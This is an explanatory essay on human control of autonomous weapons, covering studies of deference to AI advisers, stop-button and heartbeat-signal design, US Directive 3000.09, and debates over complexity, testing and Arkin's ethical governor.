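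Working with a machine for longer does not seem to make people defer to it more than to a person. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month exercise in which 62 American military cadets had either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the exercise measured how easily advice changes people's choices rather than how often they follow wrong advice.

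### Stopping a machine that is right

Military personnel may distrust a machine more than a colleague. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of an AI targeting aid already in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, writes Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The difference was largest when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. He found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

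The finding concerns which source people preferred, and a person who is wary of AI in general can still miss a particular target it has got wrong. The participants also knew that no strike would follow. Press reports claimed that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds, which would suggest much less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds are probably incorrect, and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

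Giving the Israeli participants more detailed information removed the gap between the two sources. That helps if the AI is right, but a persuasive explanation could also make people approve a bad strike if it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which overly simple or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

In 2024 researchers in Canberra studied software that labels objects on a screen by having participants choose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenarios. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that the researchers concluded people might not always give any weight to an aid's data, and called for more work on when people do give it weight.

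Like machines, people are fallible. The civilians in the aircraft study were right in 52 per cent of practice rounds, barely better than chance, even with no time limit. Experts also make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have spotted contradictions in the reports, but he still wants a person to make the final decision in close combat.

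### How many valid attacks an override costs

Suppose an operator supervising an automated weapon halts 70 per cent of its mistaken attacks and 5 per cent of its valid ones. If *e* is the share of attacks that are mistakes, the operator correctly halts 0.70 × *e* of all attacks and wrongly halts 0.05 × (1 − *e*). The two are equal when *e* is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7 per cent. Below that error rate, the operator halts more valid attacks than mistaken ones.

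| Machine's error rate | Mistakes in 6,000 attacks | Mistakes prevented | Valid attacks halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 42 | 297 |
| 6.7% | 400 | 280 | 280 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 840 | 240 |

An army that gave equal weight to missing a valid target and attacking the wrong one would remove the operator from any weapon with an error rate below 6.7 per cent. In most attacks that would be wrong, because soldiers can often attack a missed tank later but cannot undo the killing of a family by mistake. Shereshevsky also points out that the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but permit attacks on lawful targets without requiring them.

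If one mistaken attack is as bad as ten lost valid ones, the override is worth having whenever the error rate exceeds about 0.7 per cent, or about 0.07 per cent if it is as bad as a hundred. Losing a valid attack still does harm, since the tank may kill someone during that hour. For a ship's last defence against a missile, failing to fire can be worse than firing by mistake. If it is ten times worse, the override helps only when the gun is wrong more than about 42 per cent of the time.

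Operators are unlikely to keep catching 70 per cent of the machine's mistakes as it improves. If they relax with an accurate weapon and catch only 35 per cent, then at an error rate of 1 per cent they halt about 14 valid attacks for each mistake they prevent, instead of seven.

### Acting too late

The experiments barely tested how speed affects deference. Holbrook and colleagues let people take as long as they liked to answer, and the aircraft studies timed identifications, but no weapon fired in the meantime. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited attention and opaque software can together leave people with little part in a decision that is formally theirs.

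Shereshevsky illustrates the change of pace by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. One reviewer would have more than three days for each target at the first rate and 12 minutes at the second, assuming a ten-hour shift.

One person can watch only a limited number of weapons that fire by themselves. Suppose an operator supervises ten guns, and each picks a new target at random times, about once every ten minutes. The screen shows the target for 20 seconds before the gun fires, and the operator needs all 20 to check it. Together the guns start about one attack a minute, so for every three attacks the operator checks, an average of one other begins during a check and goes unchecked.

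An operator who checks three-quarters of the attacks and catches 70 per cent of the mistakes in those will catch only 52.5 per cent of mistakes overall. With 20 guns, two attacks in five go unchecked and the figure falls to 42 per cent. More training in judging targets would raise the 70 per cent but would not help with attacks she never checks.

Under supervised operation, mistaken attacks go ahead if the operator doesn't check them. If every shot needs the operator's approval, the ten-gun system prevents 77.5 per cent of mistakes but also halts nearly 29 per cent of valid attacks. The number of mistakes prevented then equals the number of valid attacks halted at an error rate of about 27 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under supervised operation. Giving each operator three guns would cut the share of unchecked attacks to about one in 11, but the army would need more than three times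 as many operators.

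## Armed robots and the first written rules, 2003 to 2023

In most of those experiments, the person made the final decision and the machine took no action on its own. Real machines sometimes move without a command, as the US Army found with its first armed ground robots.

### Three robots behind sandbags

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun on top. A nearby soldier drove it, aimed the gun and fired by remote control, watching through its cameras. Because a person ordered every shot, SWORDS was not an automated weapon, and none of its problems came from software choosing the wrong target.

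In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 of these robots to Iraq that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. It eventually sent three, in June 2007. Shay (2010) reports in *Pandora's Box* that the Army ended the trial before the robots had fired a shot and never said publicly what had happened. Shay, an Army officer who opposed arming ground robots on legal and ethical grounds, thought ending the trial was wise whatever the Army's reason.

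Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, gave a partial explanation at a conference in Pittsburgh. The turret had moved without a command, and although the gun had never fired by itself, "everybody lost confidence in it", National Defense reported. Some news stories described this as a robot rebellion. Foster-Miller, the manufacturer, said there had been only three uncommanded movements. According to Gizmodo, the company blamed one on a loose wire and another on a broken solder joint, and said that in the third a motor had burned out and the robot had slid backwards down a hill. The company had a commercial interest in defending the robot, but faults like these are common in prototypes.

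Uncommanded movement was probably only one reason why soldiers had orders to keep the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags. *Gun-toting robots*, a magazine article, lists it among several. Shay quotes an official in the Army's robotics office who mentioned unresolved technical issues and a lack of funding. The Army also had no tactics for armed ground robots, and it could not develop any until it had enough robots to train with.

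The order to stay put eliminated the danger of a robot driving off by itself, but it also left no reason to use a robot. One critic asked National Defense "why not just put it on a tripod" if the weapon could not move.

The three faults would also have needed different kinds of stop. Cutting the power would stop a turret that a loose wire had set turning, but not a robot with a dead motor on a slope, because gravity is moving it. That robot needs a spring-applied brake that electric power holds off, so that losing power locks the tracks.

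### What a stop button has to do

Factories had rules for stopping dangerous machines long before armies had armed robots. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, calls for a control that anyone can work with one obvious action, usually hitting a large red button. The stop must override every other function in every operating mode. The button stays down until somebody releases it by hand, and restarting the machine must then take a separate, deliberate action.

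The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, dated 27 June 2007, applied similar ideas to military robots in the same month that SWORDS went to Iraq. According to Erwin, in *No accidents*, it was the Pentagon's first comprehensive safety guidance for unmanned vehicles that several services would share. One of its rules, or "precepts", is that an operator must be able to abort an operation and return the robot to a safe state, "if possible". A study for the guide found that none of the more than 115 existing policy documents it searched covered this.

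The guide makes it harder to fire than to stop. A weapon may fire only after receiving two different messages in the right order, each from a separate action by whoever controls it, and both should not come from the vehicle carrying the weapon. One mistake or stray signal is therefore not enough to fire it, as with the two locks in a fuze. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends two messages for "safety significant" commands in general. Taken literally, that would include the stop command and make stopping slower and less reliable, so the rule makes sense only for commands that increase the danger.

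A stop command needs to take priority and stay in force, because radio messages can arrive late. Suppose an operator orders a robot to fire, but interference delays the message and the radio keeps resending it. Four seconds later she sees a child and presses stop. The stop gets through at once, and the old order to fire arrives a second after it. If the software obeys whichever message arrived last, the robot will fire. The old order will be blocked if the stop stays in force until somebody resets it, or if firing orders expire two seconds after the operator gives them.

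The 2007 guide raises the same problem with a drone that loses contact just after receiving an order to fire. The link returns while the drone is flying home, and it is unclear whether the drone will then carry out the order. The guide recommends limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid.

The stop button also needs its own circuit, because a button that only sends a message to the main computer will do nothing when that computer has frozen. The 2021 guide recommends separating safety software from the rest, both physically and in function, and gives the example of a ground vehicle that runs its stability checks on a different processor from its navigation. On a gun, the simplest way to do this is to put a relay in the firing circuit that the main computer cannot close by itself. The relay is an extra part that can break and leave the gun useless.

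A working stop command can still go to the wrong machine. The 2007 guide reports that during a test with two ground vehicles, the operator of one was able to log in to the other and control it. An operator who pressed stop in that situation might have halted a robot that was working properly.

Shay calculates that video from a robot on another continent takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator by satellite, and that the operator's command takes another quarter of a second to return. Even if the operator reacts instantly, a robot at walking pace covers 18 inches in that half second, and a machine gun with a rate of 800 rounds a minute fires six or seven shots. Operators of small ground robots avoid this delay by staying nearby. In towns they may have to be within a few dozen yards, because concrete and steel weaken the radio signal.

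Some machines have their best stop controls only during testing. The 2007 guide describes drones that made their first flights with an independent engine shut-off and a parachute, so that they could not leave the test range. Engineers removed both after tests had shown that the drones were safe. Removing them saves weight, but testing on a range does not include an enemy trying to make the drone misbehave.

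### The heartbeat signal

Jamming can block an ordinary stop command. On a weapon with a heartbeat signal, like the fence gun, the stop button ends the signal. Jamming, a broken aerial or a flat transmitter battery has the same effect, so one mechanism provides both an override and a safe failure.

The designers must decide how many pulses the weapon can miss. Suppose one is due every second, and interference blocks some at random.

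| Pulses lost | Average time to a shutdown if it takes 5 misses in a row | If it takes 10 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 hours | about 350 years |
| 30% | 10 minutes | nearly 3 days |
| 50% | 1 minute | 34 minutes |

Real interference tends to come in bursts, so shutdowns would be more frequent than this. Waiting for ten misses makes the weapon far more dependable on a poor link, but it also keeps running for ten seconds after a real loss of contact. A robot travelling at six miles an hour would cover about 27 metres in that time, instead of 13.

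A pulse from an automatic transmitter shows only that the transmitter works, since the operator may be asleep or dead. To guard against this, some trains require the driver to keep pressure on a handle or pedal. A soldier could hold down a trigger in the same way, but this would occupy one hand for the whole watch. The pulse also needs a code that keeps changing, or an enemy could record and replay it to keep the weapon live after its operator had tried to stop it.

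Designers decide separately what the weapon does when the timer runs out. The 2007 guide says that a robot that unexpectedly loses its command link must "transition to a pre-determined and expected state and mode". This requires the robot to be predictable, but not necessarily harmless. After a steering cable snapped, one unmanned boat described in the guide went into its preset state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off as an alternative.

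The 2021 guide adds that the machine should revert to a safe state if it unexpectedly loses communication for a set time. But in both guides, a safe state is one with an acceptable level of risk for the circumstances, and "weapons armed" is a safe state when engaging a target "(except to the enemy)". A designer could therefore argue that a drone that loses its link mid-attack is in a safe state with its warhead armed.

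Some craft are expected to lose contact, such as an underwater vehicle that cannot receive radio when it dives. The 2021 guide says a machine should be able to distinguish a planned loss of contact from an unexpected one. During a planned loss of contact, the heartbeat signal offers no protection, so the weapon has to rely on a clock, as a landmine does.

### Why a simple design ranks above a switch

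MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general standard for system safety, ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. The best is to remove it by design or, failing that, to change the design so that the risk is smaller. Safety devices come next, followed by warnings. Procedures and training come last. The 2007 guide gives much the same order, from an earlier edition of the standard. Applied to a robot whose turret sometimes swings round by itself, the ranking looks like this:

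| Measure | Example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A metal stop keeps the barrel from pointing at friendly troops | The metal holds |
| Safety device | A sensor cuts the motor's power if the turret moves without a command | The sensor and relay work |
| Warning | A buzzer sounds when the turret moves | Soldiers hear it and have time to take cover |
| Procedure | An operator watches the robot, ready to press stop | The operator is alert every time |

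A kill switch protects nobody until a person presses it, so in practice it is only as effective as the procedure in the bottom row. Suppose that, over the life of a fleet, turrets swing towards friendly troops 1,000 times. If the stop circuit works 99 per cent of the time and operators react soon enough in 70 per cent of cases, 307 swings go unstopped. A perfect circuit would reduce that only to 300. A metal stop that blocks 95 per cent of the swings would leave 50 even if no operator reacted, and about 15 if the operators and circuit performed as before.

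Both guides reflect this reasoning. The 2007 version states that "Operational procedures should not be used to replace safe design practices." The Army did roughly the opposite with SWORDS in Iraq, relying on sandbags and an order to stay put. That was understandable with three prototypes already in a war zone, and it was probably quicker than redesigning the turret.

The ranking is harder to apply to a weapon than to a factory press, because much of a weapon's hazard is intended, and a metal stop that blocks part of its arc of fire also protects any enemy there. The guides also allow a programme to depart from a precept if it records its reasons and a suitable official accepts the risk. The 2007 guide mostly uses "shall", while the 2021 precepts use "should", and the later guide calls for operators to be able to abort a mission only "if appropriate and feasible".

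The 2021 guide also acknowledges that no finite amount of testing will necessarily reveal everything that very complicated software might do. It suggests, among other things, a "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or a small, predictable program reviews what the complex software is about to do and can block it. Engineers can test the small program thoroughly even if they cannot do the same for the rest. On the fence gun, the program might check that the barrel is within its arc and that the timer has not expired, but it could not distinguish the farmer from the saboteur.

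### Directive 3000.09

Unlike the guides, which advise engineers, Directive 3000.09 is policy for the whole Department of Defense and covers how the armed forces develop, buy and use these weapons. The department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. It does not apply to mines. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, goes through the changes clause by clause. He led the group that drafted the 2012 version, so he knows the text well but is not a neutral reader. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, is much more critical of the new version.

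The 2012 directive required a weapon to break off an engagement or consult its operator if it could not finish within the intended time. The 2023 version added the intended area, a change Human Rights Watch welcomes. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could intend a weapon to search for targets across a whole sea for a week. The Hague convention of 1907, by contrast, required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour.

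If a weapon loses its link and cannot keep to its limits, it has to end the engagement, but it can remain dangerous afterward. A drone that breaks off one attack may still be armed and searching for another target.

Both versions of the directive require "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". A shutdown menu with six clearly labelled steps would meet this requirement, which is much weaker than ISO 13850's. The directive is stricter about weapons that it classes as operator-supervised. Their operators must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has failed. The 2023 version also requires system safety in line with MIL-STD-882E, which the 2012 version did not mention, so the standard's ranking now applies to these weapons too.

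Both versions of the directive exempt certain supervised defensive weapons from its special approval process, provided that they do not target people. In 2012 the exemption covered only weapons defending a base, ship or vehicle with people on it, and Scharre explains that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text also exempts networked weapons positioned away from what they defend and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, so there may be nobody nearby to shut the weapon down if its link fails.

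The 2012 text also had a clause on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, such as armed drones. If communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen, but it could still finish an attack on a target that a person had chosen.

The 2023 text omits the clause and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure. Under the rule that replaced it, a weapon is exempt from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre reads this as clarifying that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its communications link would therefore still need senior review, unless another exemption applied.

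The practical difference may be small, because the 2012 clause was itself a condition for avoiding review. But the old wording specified what the weapon must not do when the link failed, and engineers could test for that. The new wording depends on what the designers intended, and no designer intends a software fault that makes a drone hunt for targets by itself. With jamming now routine in Ukraine, the plainer rule would have been worth keeping.

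The special approval process is the directive's main restraint. Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must check, among other things, that the weapon meets the limits on time and area and that operators have clear procedures for shutting it down. The 2023 text requires a new review if an approved weapon changes substantially, for example in its algorithms or its intended targets. Scharre considers this addition particularly important.

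The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 text required the three reviewing officials to request a waiver together, but Scharre notes that any one of them can request it under the 2023 text. With a waiver, a weapon can enter service before senior officials have checked whether it follows the design rules on time, area and shutdown. Those rules are in a different part of the directive and still apply.

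Human Rights Watch also objects to softer wording. Under the 2012 text, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that this is a weaker requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who adapts. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it sets no numerical threshold itself, such as the fuze standard's one in a million.

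The group also complains, less convincingly, that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers only force "against" the wrong people or objects and so leaves out other unintended damage. The definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the laws of war and the commander's intent allow.

Human Rights Watch's central criticism, correctly, is that the directive restricts autonomous weapons without banning any. The directive allows even an autonomous weapon that targets people if senior officials approve it or the deputy secretary waives the review. The group would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any that operate without meaningful human control.

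Little is publicly known about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. At a briefing in January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. So outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous design, or whether manufacturers have kept a person in the loop to avoid the review.

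## The argument over complexity, 2014 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 does not limit how complicated an autonomous weapon may be. Some researchers think complexity itself is dangerous, because a complicated weapon can cause a disaster even when nearly every part works as designed. The main objection is that a simple weapon cannot identify whom it is killing.

### Normal accidents

The case for simplicity draws on *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow examined systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff are, and he called these accidents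 "normal".

The textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which Scharre retells in his 2016 report. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but they needed a valve that someone had left closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown it was closed. The reactor shut down, but its core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open, and its indicator light also failed.

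All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

The relief valve was there for safety. In *The Limits of Safety*, a study of accidents with nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that back-up devices often cause accidents. UNIDIR's explanation is that an extra part can interact with the others in new ways and makes the system harder to understand. It can also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

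The fence gun shows how the last of these might happen. Suppose a rule keeps patrols out of the strip while the gun is armed, and one patrol a year forgets and gets shot at. The designers then add a badge reader that stops the gun from firing at friendly soldiers 99.8 per cent of the time. Patrols begin to use the strip as a short cut and cross it 2,000 times a year. The gun now fires at four patrols a year instead of one.

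Sagan's argument applies to some safeguards more than others. An independent second lock in a fuze is worth having, and it doesn't lead soldiers to handle shells carelessly. But the lanyards on the Goldsboro bombs created a new way to arm them. Before adding a safeguard, designers need to ask what it will connect and how it will change people's behavior.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Scharre and UNIDIR both applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in 2016. Scharre's main concern was how much damage a faulty weapon could do before anyone corrected it. He compared weapons that home in on radar signals and might all use the same seeker. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew already knows or suspects is there. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can hit only one target. A reusable drone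 with several missiles, then hypothetical, might search for 8 to 24 hours and attack until it ran out of missiles. If the seeker began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM would probably do the least damage and the drone the most.

A flaw in one weapon's software is likely to be in every weapon of the same type. Scharre contrasts this with people, who make different mistakes at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting the wrong person on a given day. Together they would average one mistake a day, and would make ten or more in a day about once in nine million days. Suppose instead that 1,000 identical drones share a flaw that some rare condition, such as an odd angle of sunlight, triggers on one day in 1,000. The average is still one mistake a day, but all 1,000 drones make the mistake on the same day.

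A group of F-22 fighters had a similar failure on the type's first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down when they crossed the international date line. The crossing was foreseeable, but the tests had not covered what the software would do there.

But people are less varied than Scharre suggests. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the same software, so many of them would probably have made the same mistake. Once engineers understand a software flaw, they can correct it in every weapon, which is much harder to do with a habit of thought. But they can do this only after the flaw has caused its first serious failure.

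Opposing weapons could also interact in ways that neither side has tested. Scharre compares this risk to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. American regulators concluded that one automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and that high-frequency trading programs then drove prices down further. Other researchers dispute that explanation, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. According to most analyses, the programs at least made the crash worse.

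Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but opposing armies have no shared authority to halt their weapons, and neither will show the other its software. Scharre therefore worried about a "flash war", in which each side's machines respond to the other's faster than commanders can follow. Nobody has seen one, and markets are an imperfect guide because trades take a fraction of a second, while drones take minutes or hours to reach each other.

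Requiring a person to approve each attack loosens the coupling, because one error can't lead straight to the next. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

### Submarines and aircraft carriers

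Some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the usual examples are aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. Their staff are always looking for small failures that could grow, train constantly, and let the people on the spot deal with surprises. Their record suggests that good management can prevent more accidents than Perrow's theory allows.

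The best figures in Scharre's report come from American submarines. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 of them to causes other than combat, or one every three years. After losing USS Thresher in 1963, it began SUBSAFE, a programme that controls the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The difference is too large to be luck, but submarines improved in other ways over those 40 years, so SUBSAFE may not account for all of it.

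UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among operators would be enough for weapons that work mostly out of their sight. An alert sailor on a carrier deck can see a loose cable and shout, but nobody is beside a drone that has lost contact to notice a fault. This objection is good against the carrier example but weaker against SUBSAFE, which consists mostly of checks made before the submarine sails. An army could inspect its drones' software and parts just as strictly. Scharre has a more practical doubt, which is that few military communities are as disciplined as the American submarine service, the Soviet and Russian accident rate is far higher, and autonomous weapons will spread to many armed forces.

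Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is also less useful than it sounds, because anything with a failure rate above zero, including a rifle, will eventually fail. The important questions are how often it fails and how much harm it does. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly force each time it meets one. Even that low rate would lead to about 200 attacks on friendly forces in a war with two million such encounters.

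People inside an organisation can give very different estimates of these rates. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 flights after Challenger.

### Counting combinations and trials

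One way to measure a weapon's complexity is to count the situations its makers would have to test. The elaborate fence gun's 20 yes-or-no conditions gave 1,048,576 combinations, and each further condition would double the number. Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022), in *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, derive the same figure for a machine with 20 two-state sensors. They add that the number grows this fast only if the sensors are tightly connected, so that any reading can change what the others mean. In a loosely connected machine, the number of cases grows in proportion to the number of sensors.

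Designers can keep all 20 conditions and still make the gun much simpler to test. If they divide the conditions into five groups of four that cannot affect one another, each group has 16 combinations and the whole gun needs 80 tests. This works only if the groups are separate. At Three Mile Island, leaking moisture connected two systems that were supposed to be independent.

A weapon that recognises targets in pictures cannot be split up like this, because what one pixel means depends on the pixels around it. Haug and colleagues calculate that a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 10²⁸,⁸⁵⁴ forms. The true number is much larger, because they add the numbers of possible values for each pixel's three colours instead of multiplying them. Testers do not need to try every picture, since most are meaningless speckle and many others look alike. But they have to judge which pictures the machine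 will treat as alike, and it may not group them as a person would.

Conventional software has a problem too, because even a low error rate leaves many errors in a large program. Scharre cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. At those lower rates, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would still contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless. NASA got the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines down to no known errors, but this took teams of engineers a great deal of work.

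Testers can also count a weapon's mistakes without examining how it works. An army might want to show that a weapon attacks the wrong thing less than once in 100,000 decisions. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a mistake would be 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 300,000. A weapon that completes 300,000 trials without a mistake has therefore met the requirement with 95 per cent confidence. At 1,000 trials a day, this takes 300 days. If the weapon makes one mistake, the number of trials needed rises to about 474,000.

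In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that quantifying the reliability of life-critical software takes an infeasible amount of testing, even when the software is built to tolerate faults. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was less pessimistic. He showed that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and warned that those who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Both conclusions can be right, because the amount of testing needed depends on the failure rate the army demands.

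The trials also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. The engineer Robert Marks, one of Haug's co-authors, argues for developing autonomous weapons in *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020), but he accepts that they are harder to test than self-driving cars. Cars can be tested on ordinary roads, where nobody is trying to make them crash, while there are few wars in which to test weapons. An enemy who finds a situation in which the weapon errs can create it repeatedly, and the error rate of 1 in 100,000 then no longer predicts how often the weapon will err in combat.

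### The landmine objection

Marks uses the landmine as his example of a weapon that is easy to test. A pressure sensor sets it off, those who plant it know exactly how it works, and it takes little testing to establish what it will and won't do.

Critics of simplicity see the landmine as the obvious counterexample. Its behavior is predictable, but it will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. Testing a simple weapon shows how often it makes such mistakes without making them any rarer. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and a machine can do that only with better sensors and more complicated software. On this view, an army that insists on simplicity gives up the weapons that might spare civilians.

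An invented example illustrates the value of distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Suppose 90 civilians and 10 soldiers cross open ground. A mine goes off under everyone who steps on it, and the army replaces it each time. A more complicated weapon attacks 95 per cent of the soldiers and mistakenly attacks 5 per cent of the civilians. Elsewhere, a fence and warning signs keep out all but one civilian.

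| Share of victims who are civilians | Open ground | Fenced ground |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | 90% | 9% |
| Weapon that recognises soldiers | 32% | 0.5% |

The objection is strong, because the recogniser saves most of the civilians in the open. But although it is right 95 per cent of the time, almost a third of its victims are still civilians, because so many more civilians than soldiers come into view. The fence does more good than the recogniser, and using both is far better than using either alone. However, the army can seldom build such a fence on ground it doesn't hold, and when it attacks, it holds none of the ground ahead.

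Better recognition would not solve every case. A soldier who is surrendering may look much like one who is about to throw a grenade. UNIDIR asks how a weapon that may attack any unidentified vehicle in one place would detect that an ambulance or a bus full of civilians had changed the situation.

### Simple tasks and hard limits

Marks proposes to solve the complexity problem by giving the weapon one narrow job. In Mind Matters' *US Military Updates Autonomous Killer Robot Policy*, he offers "keep it simple" as a rule of thumb and Harpy as the model. Harpy circles until an enemy radar illuminates it, then follows the beam to the radar and destroys it. It does not have to tell soldiers from children because it attacks only radars. Its simplicity comes from the choice of target, so the same approach would work for submarines or incoming missiles but not for infantry in a village.

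Haug and colleagues write that such missiles have historically worked flawlessly, but they give no figures. A weapon with a narrow job can also still be used in an unrestricted setting. Scharre points out that whoever launches a Harpy decides that radars somewhere in a large area are worth attacking, without knowing which ones it will find or who lives next to them.

Even a weapon with a narrow task can fail in an unforeseen way. *The Case for Killer Robots* describes German torpedoes of the Second World War that homed in on engine noise, including that of the submarine that had fired them. At first, crews switched off their engines after firing. Later, the designers kept the torpedo's acoustic sensor off until it was far enough away, which protected the submarine even though the torpedo still could not recognise it.

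That suggests a compromise in which designers put a complicated recogniser inside simple limits that it cannot change, similar to the checkpoint in the Pentagon's 2021 safety guide. A drone might search only inside a marked square, for 20 minutes, with one warhead. If the recogniser fails completely, the drone can make at most one mistaken attack, inside the square and within 20 minutes.

The limits do not make the recogniser more accurate, so 1,000 such drones could still make 1,000 mistaken attacks. An army could reduce that danger by launching ten at a time and checking what each group hit before sending the next. It would then discover a shared flaw after ten attacks. This would be slow, and useless against an enemy that the army can beat only by attacking all at once.

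American bases already use a version of this compromise against rockets and mortar shells. Software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as a no-fire zone. Before letting the gun engage, an operator checks that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre favors this arrangement because the software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the person can handle situations the programmers didn't foresee.

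### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed a more ambitious limit, which he called an ethical governor. The rest of the weapon's software chooses a target and proposes an attack. The governor then checks the proposal against rules that programmers have written from the laws of war and the commander's orders. It blocks any attack that would break these rules, and it cannot start an attack itself.

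Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, thought Arkin's governor would make weapons less useful. He called it a bottleneck, a word he took from Arkin, and feared that it could block legitimate attacks as well as unlawful ones. He also objected that it could check only a finite set of behaviours and could not learn, so people would have to keep adjusting it. He wanted weapons that continue to learn about targeting while in use.

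The features he disliked are mostly advantages for safety. Engineers can test a finite set of rules, and a component that does not learn will keep following them. Blocking too many attacks is a real drawback, but a commander can see it happening and ask for a change.

The governor's greater weakness is that it relies on the recogniser to identify targets. If its rules forbid attacks on civilians but the recogniser labels a boy carrying a pipe as a soldier with a rocket launcher, the governor detects no violation and allows the attack. A single misreading has defeated both, which is the common-cause failure that fuze designers try to avoid. A limit on area or time does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on identifying the target. The governor could have its own cameras and recogniser, but then it would no longer be simple, and two recognisers trained on similar pictures might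 well make the same mistake.

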